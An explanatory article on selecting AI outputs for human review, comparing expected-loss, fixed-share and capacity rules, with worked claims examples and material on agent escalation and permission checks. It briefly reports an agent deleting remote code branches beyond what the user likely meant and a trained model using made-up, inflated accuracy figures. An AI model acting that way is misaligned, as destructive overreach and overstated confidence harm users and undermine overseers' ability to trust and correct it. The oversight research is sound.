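# Choosing Which AI Outputs People Review: Expected Loss, Fixed Shares and Reviewer Capacity

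## The decision to send an output to a person

Organisations increasingly let AI systems make routine decisions or write first drafts. A system may sort loan applications, flag comments for removal, answer customers' letters or change a company's code. Most of its outputs are right, and a person could often correct the wrong ones if they saw them in time. But review takes staff time and delays the outputs, so an organisation that reviewed everything would lose much of the benefit of using the system. Organisations therefore have to choose which outputs a person sees before they take effect. Researchers and engineers have studied this choice under several names, including "classification with a reject option", "selective prediction", "learning to defer" and, in factories, "sampling inspection".

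Deciding which outputs to send to a person is difficult mostly because errors differ so much in the harm they do. A bad film recommendation spoils an evening at worst, while a bad loan decision can cost a lender thousands. The outputs that are wrong most often may not do the most damage, so a review policy can catch many errors and still miss the most harmful ones.

### Terms and rules

*Escalation* means sending an output to a person for review before it takes effect. Whether it is worth doing depends on three quantities. The *error probability* is the chance that a given output is wrong, estimated before anyone checks it. The *error cost* is the loss if a wrong output takes effect. The *review cost* is the staff time and delay that one review takes, expressed in the same unit as the error cost (here, pounds). The *expected loss* is the error probability multiplied by the error cost. If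 an output can be wrong in several ways, as when a letter to a customer might state the wrong sum or go to the wrong address, the expected loss is the sum of the products for each kind of error.

An error probability is an estimate and can be inaccurate. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, 10% of the outputs to which it gives a 10% error probability are wrong. Checking calibration requires many outputs, because a single output is either right or wrong.

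Three rules for choosing what to escalate compete in practice:

- The *expected-loss rule* escalates an output when its expected loss exceeds the review cost.
- The *fixed-share rule* reviews a set percentage of outputs, either a random draw or the top of a ranking.
- The *capacity rule* reviews as many outputs as the staff can handle, starting from the top of a ranking.

If the number of outputs doubles and the mix stays the same, the number of reviews doubles under the expected-loss and fixed-share rules but does not change under the capacity rule. If the outputs become riskier but their number stays the same, reviews increase only under the expected-loss rule.

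### A thousand outputs a day

Suppose a firm uses a system to answer customers' claims. The system produces 1,000 outputs a day, and each review costs £4. The outputs fall into four classes. Class A is routine replies. Class B is replies to muddled requests, where mistakes are common and require a second letter. Class C is large payments on clear facts, and class D is large payments on disputed facts.

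| Class | Outputs a day | Error probability | Error cost | Expected loss per output | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.02 | £10 | £0.20 | £120 |
| B | 250 | 0.20 | £10 | £2 | £500 |
| C | 100 | 0.02 | £1,000 | £20 | £2,000 |
| D | 50 | 0.10 | £1,000 | £100 | £5,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | £7,620 |

With no review, the company should expect 69 wrong outputs and a loss of £7,620 a day. Classes A and B account for 62 of the errors but only £620 of the loss. The other seven errors, in classes C and D, cost £7,000.

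We assume for now that reviewers correct every error in the outputs they see. Their *catch rate* (the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects) is therefore 100%, and we also assume they make no *false corrections*, which are changes of a right output into a wrong one. This overstates how well reviewers perform, but it simplifies the arithmetic. Reviewing everything then costs £4,000 a day and eliminates the loss from errors, which makes it £3,620 a day cheaper than reviewing nothing. The remaining question is how far below £4,000 a good selection of outputs to review can bring the daily total.

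### Ranking and cut-off

Every checking policy involves two choices that people tend to treat as one. The *ranking* is the order in which outputs get a reviewer's attention, and the *cut-off* is the point in the ranking above which the organisation sends outputs to a person.

Suppose the company has time for 50 reviews a day, at a cost of £200. If it ranks outputs by error probability, all 50 reviews go to class B, where they remove ten expected errors worth £100 in total. If it ranks them by expected loss, all 50 go to class D, where they remove five expected errors worth £5,000 in total. Ranking by probability catches twice as many errors but saves only a fiftieth as much money. Ranking by error cost alone would do better than ranking by probability, but it would rank classes C and D equally. A random draw is also a ranking, but it uses no information about the outputs.

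The cut-off can vary even when the ranking is fixed. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways to define the goal of a classifier that may decline to answer. In the cost-based version, each refusal is assigned a loss, and the aim is to minimise the combined loss from errors and refusals. The bounded-improvement version sets a maximum average loss for the answers that go through, and the aim is to answer as often as possible within that limit. The bounded-coverage version sets a minimum share of cases that must go through, and the aim is to minimise the average loss among them.

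Franc and colleagues proved that all three versions lead to the same kind of selection. For each input *x*, the system computes the conditional risk *r(x)*, which is the expected loss of the answer given that input. It lets the answer through if *r(x)* is below a threshold α, refuses if the risk is above α, and lets the answer through with some fixed probability if the two are equal. The versions differ only in where α falls and how they treat ties. When each refusal is assigned a fixed loss, α equals that loss. When the share of refusals is fixed, α is the risk at which the ranking by *r(x)* reaches that share.

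In the example, the expected-loss rule sets α at £4. A company that instead reviews the riskiest 10% of its outputs reviews 100 of them. These include all 50 outputs in class D and 50 of the 100 in class C, which all have the same expected loss. So α is £20, and each class C output has an even chance of going out unreviewed.

The expected-loss rule, a ranked fixed share and a ranked capacity rule can all use the same ranking, so they need differ only in where they set the cut-off. Random sampling differs from all three because it ignores the ranking. The policies also need different information. Franc and colleagues call a score "proper" if it puts inputs in the same order as their conditional risk, and they show that such a score is enough to build the best selection. A manager with 50 reviews to hand out therefore needs only the order. The expected-loss rule also needs the size of each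 expected loss, since it compares that with the cost of a review. If the company in the example overstated every error cost threefold, the order would still be D, C, B, A. But the apparent expected loss of a class B output would rise from £2 to £6, above the £4 review cost, and the expected-loss rule would add 250 reviews a day that cost more than they save.

The proof assumes the same refusal cost for every input. When some reviews take five minutes and others take an afternoon, ranking outputs by expected loss alone no longer gives the best order for review.

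### Character readers and telephone parts

The expected-loss rule and the ranked fixed share both have a precursor in Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), which dealt with recognising printed characters corrupted by poor printing or electrical noise. The system had a channel for each character and a "rejection channel" for those it should decline to name. Chow's main criterion was the lowest expected risk, and the alternative was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the optimum rule, which is to decline when the expected loss of the best guess exceeds the expected loss from declining, and derived a general relation between errors and rejections. The analysis assumes that the relevant probabilities are fully known, but *The Data Replication Method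 for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they usually aren't in real problems.

Factories had earlier treated the amount of inspection as an economic question. At the Bell System, the American telephone company, Dodge and Romig (1929) described a sampling method in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*. An inspector checks a random sample from each lot, accepts the lot if the sample has no more than an allowed number of defects, and otherwise inspects every remaining piece. In their worked example, lots of 1,000 pieces normally contain 1% defectives, and the buyer tolerates a 10% risk of accepting a lot with 5%. The plan that needs the least inspection samples 130 pieces, allows three defects, and averages 164 inspections per lot. Dodge and Romig's later *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) dates the underlying ideas to 1924 and 1927. Its theory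 assumes that inspection "never overlooks a defect", just as the reviewers above were assumed to be perfect. This kind of sampling judges the whole lot on the premise that its pieces come from the same conditions, which is plainly not true of the four classes in the earlier example.

### Why the question has returned with agents

A character reader decides once per character whether to send its output to a person, while a language-model agent (a language model with tools to run code, send messages or edit files) makes that decision at every action. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) note in *Act or Escalate?* that each time an agent calls a tool or commits a change to a codebase, it has in effect decided not to ask.

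The harm an error would cause can differ as widely between steps of a single task as between classes A and D. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the parallel versions of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An error in the listing would have done almost no harm, but the deletion was destructive and irreversible.

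Steps like that deletion seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, of which 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are uncertain because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built around the model. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

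Asking a person to approve everything can lead them to approve without checking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and approved 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic reads the figure as a sign of reflexive clicking. That may be part of the explanation, but most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands, as the company also says, and both would raise the approval rate. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the prompts, by default on several of its plans, with an automated check that blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, if the agent cannot make progress. The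 user now sees only a small selection of actions, so the usefulness of their review depends largely on how the software selects them.

Current engineering advice often selects outputs for review without multiplying the chance of an error by the loss it would cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating an action if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if it is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. This rule is easy to build and explain. But with a confidence threshold of, say, 85%, the first trigger would catch class B and miss class D, so the company would depend on the other two to catch the expensive cases. The rule also doesn't rank the flagged outputs, so it doesn't help staff choose which to review when there are more than they can read.

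For agents, the decision also involves timing. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior at any step. The junior compares the escalation fee plus the expected loss from the senior's errors with the cost of the remaining steps plus the expected loss from its own errors. Early in a task, many steps remain, so the junior needs more confidence to justify continuing alone. The required confidence falls as the task nears its end.

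If an organisation doesn't choose a cut-off for escalation, the model's own cut-off applies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, let each model decide whether to act or escalate, and estimated the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. Neither architecture nor size predicted the differences across the eight models. None of them is a leading model of late 2026, so these figures will become outdated, but any single fixed threshold would still fail to match the costs of different errors. At £4 a review, escalation is worthwhile for a £10 error only when the agent is less than 60% sure, and for a £1,000 error whenever it is less than 99.6% sure. An agent that always escalated below 91% would send classes B and D to a person and let class C through,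 with its £2,000 a day.

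## Escalating when the expected loss exceeds the cost of review

Each of the eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested had a threshold for escalating, but nobody had set it based on the costs. The expected-loss rule sets the threshold by comparing the expected loss with the cost of review. The best argument for the rule is that no other policy using the same information can achieve a lower total cost, which can be proved in a few lines.

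### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose a system gives an answer that has probability *p* of being right. A wrong answer costs *L* and a review costs *c*. If the organisation lets the answer through, it loses nothing when the answer is right and *L* when it is wrong, so it should expect to lose (1 − *p*)*L*. If it sends the answer to a reviewer who corrects every error, it pays *c* either way. Escalation is cheaper when

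*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

Dividing both sides by *L* and rearranging gives

*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the confidence below which the organisation should escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, if the confidence is well calibrated, this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. A lower threshold lets through answers whose expected loss exceeds the cost of a review, and a higher one escalates answers whose review costs more than it saves. If the system overstates its confidence by five percentage points throughout, it escalates as though the threshold were five points lower, which raises the expected cost.

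With a £4 review, this formula gives the cut-offs quoted earlier, 0.60 for a £10 error and 0.996 for a £1,000 error. An answer with 90% confidence is not worth reviewing if an error would cost £10, because the expected loss is £1, a quarter of the cost of a review. If an error would cost £1,000, the answer is worth reviewing, because the expected loss is £100, 25 times the cost of a review.

The earlier example of a thousand daily outputs shows how much money a single confidence threshold can waste. The system is 98% confident in its outputs in classes A and C, 80% in class B and 90% in class D.

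| Policy | Classes reviewed | Reviews a day | Cost of reviews | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 0 | £0 | £7,620 | £7,620 |
| Confidence below 85% | B | 250 | £1,000 | £7,120 | £8,120 |
| Confidence below 95% | B and D | 300 | £1,200 | £2,120 | £3,320 |
| Review everything | All | 1,000 | £4,000 | £0 | £4,000 |
| Expected-loss rule | C and D | 150 | £600 | £620 | £1,220 |

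A threshold of 85% is worse than no review, because reviewing class B costs £1,000 and avoids only £500 of losses. The best single confidence threshold here is 95%, but it still leaves class C unreviewed. Raising it above 98% would send class C to review, along with the 600 routine replies in class A, because the system is equally confident in both.

Nothing can beat £1,220 with the same information. Every output costs the company either its expected loss or the £4 for a review, and the rule picks the smaller of the two each time. A sum of the smallest possible terms is the smallest possible sum. (The company does need enough staff for 150 reviews a day.)

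The rule lets 62 of the 69 errors through because catching them would cost more than the errors do. Catching the 50 in class B would take £1,000 of reviews, or £20 for each £10 error, and catching the 12 in class A would cost £200 each. A manager who finds 62 uncorrected letters a day unacceptable probably thinks that a bad letter costs more than £10. The manager may well be right, and the remedy is to raise that figure. If it is above £20, the rule sends class B to reviewers too.

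The company can use the same calculation to decide when to change its policy. If better software cut the cost of a review to £1.50, class B outputs would be worth reviewing at the original loss of £10 per error. If a new model made only one error in 500 class C outputs, the expected loss per output would fall to £2, below the £4 cost of a review, and the company could stop reviewing them.

Confidence thresholds make sense where every error is equally harmful. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* describes a system in which a small model answers first, a confidence score determines whether a larger model should redo the answer, and a second check determines whether a person should take over. The tests used general and medical question sets. If each wrong answer counts equally, a confidence threshold and the expected-loss rule select the same cases. They select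 different cases when a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than one about the name of a bone.

### Chow's rule and the price of fewer errors

Chow's rule for character recognition is the same comparison. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule compactly for two classes. Let *w* be the probability of the more likely class. The system rejects the case if *w* is below a threshold *t*, and the best *t* depends on the relative costs of an error (*L*) and a rejection (*c*). If a correct answer costs nothing, the best *t* is 1 − *c*/*L*.

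When there are only two possible answers, the likelier one has a probability of at least one half, so a confidence threshold below one half never sends an answer for review. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, reviewing a yes-or-no answer is therefore never worthwhile when the review costs more than half as much as a mistake. At £4 a review, this rules out reviewing any yes-or-no answer where a mistake costs less than £8, however unsure the system is.

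Chow's 1970 paper also shows how many errors each extra rejection removes. If a company raises its threshold slightly from *t*, the newly rejected cases have confidence of about *t*, and a share 1 − *t* of them would have been wrong. A hundred more rejections therefore remove about 40 errors at a threshold of 0.60, but only 0.4 at 0.996. The company should stop raising the threshold when 1 − *t* multiplied by the cost of an error is no more than the cost of a rejection.

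A company that knows how its rejection rate changes with the threshold can use this relation to calculate its error rate without finding out which answers were wrong. The calculation requires accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off if the estimated probabilities contain errors.

### When an output can be wrong in several ways

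Error probability multiplied by error cost is a special case of a more general formula. Write *h(x)* for the system's answer to input *x*, and ℓ(*y*, *h(x)*) for the loss from giving that answer when the truth is *y*. The conditional risk that Franc and colleagues use for their ranking is

*r(x)* = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) ℓ(*y*, *h(x)*),

where the sum runs over every possible truth *y*. Each term is the probability of one state of affairs multiplied by the loss it would bring. If a right answer costs nothing and every wrong answer costs the same amount *L*, the terms for the wrong answers add up to *L* times the probability of being wrong. That is the product used so far.

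Multiplying a single error probability by a single cost doesn't work when different mistakes have different costs. Suppose a letter has a 10% chance of a misspelt name (£1), a 1% chance of stating the wrong payment (£300) and a 0.1% chance of enclosing another customer's medical records (£2,500). If the losses add up, the expected loss is £0.10 + £3 + £2.50, or £5.60. That justifies a £4 review, although none of the three risks would justify it alone.

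For this letter, multiplying the combined chance of the three mistakes, 11.1%, by a single cost can give a badly wrong expected loss. Using the cost of the most common mistake gives 11 pence, and using the simple average of the three costs gives about £104. An organisation that wants to use a single multiplication has to weight each cost by how often that mistake occurs, which amounts to multiplying each mistake's chance by its cost and adding the results.

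Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applied the same calculation to choosing the answer itself. The best answer is the one with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the most probable one. In Elkan's example, a credit-card company refuses a large payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The company should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15.5%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above about 2.3%.

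The costs needn't be in money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness, and shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change the best decisions. A hospital could therefore compare the costs of errors and reviews in minutes of a doctor's time, if it could express both that way.

Every cost should be measured from the same starting point. Elkan found costs measured inconsistently in a well-known set of German credit data. Its cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The table counts lost profit as a cost but ignores earned profit. An organisation could make the same mistake with escalation if it counted the delay to a customer as part of the review cost but left delay out of the cost of sending a second, corrected letter.

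### Uncertainty scores and error probabilities

Many systems attach an uncertainty score to their outputs. One common score is *entropy*, which measures in bits how widely a system spreads its probability over the possible answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and one bit when two answers each have half. Multiplying such a score by the error cost does not give an expected loss.

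If a system assigns a probability of 50% to each of two answers, the entropy is one bit and the chance of error is 50%. If it assigns 80% to one answer and 1% to each of twenty others, the entropy is about 1.6 bits, but the chance of error is only 20%. A company that ranked outputs by entropy would review the second output first, although it is less than half as likely to be wrong.

Hellman and Raviv proved that the error probability is at most half the entropy in bits, but it can be well below that limit. The first output's error probability equals its limit of 50%, while the second output has a limit of 79% and an error probability of 20%. If an error costs £10, using the limit gives the second output an expected loss of £7.90, which would justify a £4 review. Its actual expected loss is £2, which is less than the review would cost.

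A language model may spread its probability over ten wordings of one correct answer, so entropy over the wordings is high even though the model is very unlikely to be wrong.

The organisation can still use these scores by converting them into error probabilities. To do this, it can collect past outputs with similar scores and calculate the share that were wrong. Franc and colleagues propose a more direct method, which fits a model to past losses and uses it to predict the loss from each new answer. If the past losses are in pounds, the prediction is too, so the organisation can compare it directly with the cost of a review.

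### A review as a purchase of information

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard objected to measuring uncertainty without considering its consequences. Shannon's information theory assigns the same amount of information to losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper if the two events are equally probable. Howard proposed measuring information by its value to the decision-maker, which is the expected profit with the information minus the expected profit without it.

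Howard illustrated this with a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely. Without further information, the best bid is 1.25 and the expected profit is 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to the company's expected profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. Knowing the rival bid is far more useful, even though its range is only twice as wide, because the company can bid just below the rival when the contract is worth having and otherwise stay out.

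A perfect reviewer is equivalent to the clairvoyant. The review saves the error cost if the output is wrong and changes nothing if it is right. Its expected value is therefore the error probability multiplied by the error cost, which is the expected loss.

Howard treated the value of clairvoyance as an upper limit on what anyone should pay for a real investigation. The same limit applies to reviews, and a review is worth less than the limit if the reviewer misses some errors. In the example, a review is worth at most £2 for a class B output and £100 for a class D output. The company might buy a more expensive check for class D, such as a phone call to the claimant. For class B, it could look for a quick check that costs less than £2.

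Information is useful only if it could change the output. Suppose the system can't determine whether a claimant's roof is slate or tile, but the insurance pays the same for both. There is no reason to ask a person, however uncertain the classification is.

### Comparing the machine with the person

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every rejected case, whoever handles it afterwards. In practice, people find some cases much harder than others, and *learning to defer* methods take this into account. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) replaces the fixed loss with the loss from the decision the person would make on that case. If the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never errs, the two approaches are equivalent once the fixed loss is adjusted to match.

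*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the best rule for adding deferral to an existing model. The system should defer when

(machine's expected loss) − (person's expected loss) > *c*.

A class C output has an expected loss of £20. If a reviewer's mistakes would leave an expected loss of £5, review saves £15 and is worth its £4 cost. If they would leave £17, review saves only £3, and the company should release the output without it. The best outputs to send for review are those on which the person does much better than the machine, and these may not be the ones the machine is most likely to get wrong. For example, neither may be able to assess a badly blurred photograph of a damaged car.

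A company rarely knows the person's expected loss on a new case, so it has to estimate that loss from past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a system using only samples of the expert's decisions. The system learns a classifier and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. Treating deferral as one more option, with its own cost on each training case, turns the problem into cost-sensitive classification of the kind Elkan studied. They proved that their training method is *consistent*, meaning roughly that with enough data it leads to the best deferral rule.

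### Limiting missed support instead of pricing errors

Some organisations can't agree on how much loss to assign to an error but can say how many missed opportunities for help they would tolerate. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework around such a limit. "Support" means anything an agent can call on before it acts, such as a question to the user, a person's advice or a database query.

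The *value of support* is the probability that support would materially improve the agent's output, given the task and what the agent would have done alone. The *missed-support error* is the share of cases the agent handled alone, out of all cases in which support would have helped. The aim is to use support as rarely as possible while keeping the missed-support error below a chosen limit, such as 10%.

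Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to call for support when its value exceeds a threshold, choosing at random among cases exactly at the threshold if needed. Every call counts the same, but a call on a case with a value of 40% is twice as likely to prevent a miss as a call on a case with a value of 20%. Taking cases in order of value, highest first, and stopping once few enough misses remain therefore keeps misses within the limit with the fewest calls.

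An agent's confidence can be a poor guide to this value. In one of the paper's examples, an agent confidently judges an Alzheimer's patient to be healthy, when consulting a clinician and running further tests would have corrected the diagnosis. Conversely, an agent may be unsure when nobody available knows any better.

In practice, an agent doesn't know the value of support in advance and learns whether it would have helped only by asking for it. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose therefore scores each case and always seeks support when the score is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it still seeks support with a small fixed probability. The equivalent in review is a *random floor*, a small random sample of the outputs that a risk-based rule would leave unreviewed.

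The algorithm then raises the threshold slightly if support helped on a case above it, and lowers it by much more if support helped on a case below it, because each such case below the threshold stands for many similar ones that nobody checked. With a 5% chance of checking below the threshold and a 10% limit on misses, one such discovery lowers the threshold as much as 170 successes above it raise it. With high probability, the observed missed-support error stays within the limit plus a margin that shrinks as helpful cases accumulate. This guarantee needs no assumptions about the data and holds even if the score is poor, though a poor score makes the agent ask for help more often.

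Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household robot plans and hard mathematics problems, with three models on each. They first let each model decide when to seek support, then set the algorithm's limit on missed support to the rate that the model had reached. Scores learned from a numerical representation of the task led to fewer calls for support than the model's own decisions in all 12 combinations of task and model. The models' raw confidence was unreliable and sometimes led to many more calls. These results are decent evidence that a system can learn when help is useful, but weaker evidence about office reviewers, since the help came from sources such as patient records, database queries and a stronger reasoner.

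Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also gives every miss the same weight and every call the same cost. In the claims example, with perfect reviewers, the value of support is the error probability. A 10% limit on missed errors would then send all of classes B and D to reviewers, plus about half of A and C at random. That would take 655 reviews and bring the daily total to about £3,665. If the company instead limited missed losses to 10% of the £7,620, it could review all of class D and 93 of the 100 outputs in class C. The total would fall to £1,332, close to what the expected-loss rule achieves. As a step in this direction, Kiyani and colleagues suggest that future work measure how much value support adds instead of only whether it helps.

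### Getting an agent to follow the rule

Elkan recommended first training a system to estimate probabilities from unaltered training data, then using those estimates and the costs to compute the best decision. When a cost changes, only the second step has to change. The common alternative was to change the mix of training examples so that the system would favour the less costly mistake, but Elkan argued that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods.

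Ordinary software can do the second step for a language-model agent, or the agent can attempt it itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether agents could do it. They gave the models the likely accuracy of a prediction and, in some runs, also told them that a wrong answer would cost four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, the agent should escalate when the prediction is less than 75% likely to be correct. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without the cost statement. Adding the statement alone barely helped, but adding both the statement and extended thinking raised the figure to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8% with the cost statement, and to 87.1% when it also had more room to reason.

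Training worked better than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed the multiplication and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost every decision correctly, even on film preferences, which it had not been trained on. But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy from hotel-booking and loan decisions, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% where an error cost four times as much as escalating. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used accuracy figures it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%, which were systematically too high.

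## Reviewing a fixed share of outputs

When a company reviews a random 15% of its outputs, it selects them without using accuracy or cost figures, so invented accuracy figures like the Qwen model's can't affect which ones it reviews.

The fixed-share rule has two versions. In a *random share*, every output has the same chance of review. A *ranked share* takes the outputs at the top of a list, usually those with the lowest confidence scores. Reviewing a random 15% of outputs corrects about 15% of the errors and shows how often the system is wrong. Reviewing a ranked 15% should correct more errors, but the company learns nothing about the outputs further down the list. People can easily defend one version with arguments that apply only to the other.

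### The case for a fixed percentage

Both versions make the workload predictable. If the system produces 1,000 outputs a day and the share is 15%, people review 150 of them, whatever the outputs contain. At ten minutes each, that is 25 hours of work a day, and a manager who can forecast the number of claims can plan staffing weeks ahead. Under the expected-loss rule, a storm that brings in many disputed claims could double the number of reviews overnight.

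Neither version requires anyone to put a number on the harm an error does. Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, objects to cost-based rules because costs are hard to obtain, differ between kinds of mistake and change over time. When doctors classify images of tissue, for example, a missed cancer and a false alarm both harm the patient, but unequally and by amounts that are usually unknown. Guan's method instead caps the share of cases that the system may decline to classify, with one cap for each class, and searches for the thresholds that give the lowest error rates within those caps. It produces a set of options, some with fewer misses and others with fewer false alarms, and the user picks one. The user must still judge how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer, but a hospital may find it easier to choose between two sets of results than to specify costs in advance.

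A ranked share needs scores that put the outputs in a sensible order, although the scores needn't be accurate probabilities. A random share needs no scores, so it is very easy to audit. With a list of the day's outputs, a record of the draw and the review log, an auditor can confirm that the company followed its policy without knowing how the system works. Random selection also keeps dishonest claimants from learning which kinds of claim always escape review, which is one reason for tax authorities to keep some audits random.

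### Measuring the error rate

If a company draws *n* outputs at random and reviewers find that *k* of them are wrong, *k*/*n* is an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Over many draws, its average equals the true rate, however badly the system judges its own confidence. A ranked share, made up of the outputs judged most likely to be wrong, doesn't give an unbiased estimate because its error rate will normally be higher than the overall rate, by an unknown amount.

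An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Its standard error, which measures how far it typically falls from the truth, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the true error rate. In the claims example, *p* is 6.9%. A day's sample of 150 should contain about ten errors, and about 95% of such samples give an estimate within four percentage points of the truth. One day's figure therefore can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 9%. After 20 days and 3,000 checks, the margin is about 0.9 points.

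The precision depends mainly on the number of checks and hardly at all on the percentage. Baudin (2017), a manufacturing consultant, recalls in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* that American pollsters used samples of about 2,000 people to predict the votes of 130 million to within three points. If the claims company handled 100 outputs a day, a 15% share would give it 15 checks and a margin of 13 points. With 100,000 outputs a day, it would make 15,000 checks for a margin of 0.4 points, which is probably more precision than it needs. An organisation that samples to measure should therefore fix the number of checks and let the percentage fall as volume grows.

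Often the reviewers find no errors at all. This doesn't show that the error rate is zero, and Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives how much it does show. If each output has probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound *U* is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05 and

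*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Random checks with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The bound is close to 3 divided by the number of checks, so ruling out an error rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many checks. At 150 checks a day, the company needs 20 days of checks with no errors to show that its error rate is below 0.1%.

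The bound can also help a company that uses the expected-loss rule decide when to stop reviewing a class. Class C outputs are no longer worth reviewing when their error probability falls below 0.4%, and it takes 748 checks with no errors found to show that it has. The company already reviews all 100 class C outputs a day, so if a new model made errors rare in that class, it could gather this evidence in eight days.

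The formula assumes that every output has the same chance of being wrong and that one error makes no other error more or less likely. Lonkar warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent can seriously understate the uncertainty. Suppose the 2,995 checks cover about 300 templates, with ten letters from each, and a fault in a template causes an error in all ten. The company then has about 300 independent observations, which support a bound of 1%, not 0.1%. The error rate must also stay the same throughout the sample, so the company can't simply add checks from before a model update to checks from after it. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise the errors in the outputs they check.

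Supporting several claims at once takes more evidence than supporting one. A company might want to show that amounts, names, dates, addresses and account numbers each have an error rate below 0.1%. Five separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence that all five claims are true. Lonkar suggests dividing the 5% risk of a false claim among them. At 1% each, the company needs 4,603 error-free checks of each field.

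### Errors caught and money saved

Reviewing 15% of outputs can catch errors well or badly, depending on how the company picks the 150. The table again assumes perfect reviewers.

| Policy | Errors corrected a day | Cost of reviews | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | £0 | £7,620 | £7,620 |
| Random 15% | About 10 | £600 | £6,477 | £7,077 |
| 15% with the highest error probability | 30 | £600 | £7,320 | £7,920 |
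| 15% with the highest expected loss | 7 | £600 | £620 | £1,220 |
| Review everything | 69 | £4,000 | £0 | £4,000 |

Reviewing the random share removes 15% of the expected loss, or £1,143, for £600. Reviewing the outputs with the highest error probability instead uses the whole share on class B, where reviews cost more than they save. This corrects three times as many errors as the random share, but it costs £843 a day more overall and is worse than no review. If every error cost the same, ranking by probability would be better than choosing at random, so a company that doesn't know its error costs can't tell which method is better for it.

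The ranking is at fault, because reviewing 15% of outputs in order of expected loss gives the same total as the expected-loss rule. But the totals match only because classes C and D make up exactly 15% of the outputs. Suppose that one day 100 more class C payments replace 100 of the routine replies. The fixed share still stops at 150 reviews. Not reviewing the other 100 payments saves £400 but leaves an expected loss of £2,000. On a day with no large payments, the fixed share spends £600 on reviewing class B to avoid £300 of losses. An organisation could correct the percentage each time the mix changes, but it would need the error probabilities and costs that the fixed share was meant to avoid needing.

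### Deming's all-or-none rule

Reviewing a random 15% of outputs costs less than reviewing none, but reviewing 16% costs less still. Each extra percentage point adds ten reviews, which cost £40 and avoid an average of £76.20 in losses, so the total cost keeps falling until it reaches £4,000, when the company reviews everything. If the average expected loss were £3 per output instead of £7.62, each review would cost more than it saved on average, and the best share would be zero.

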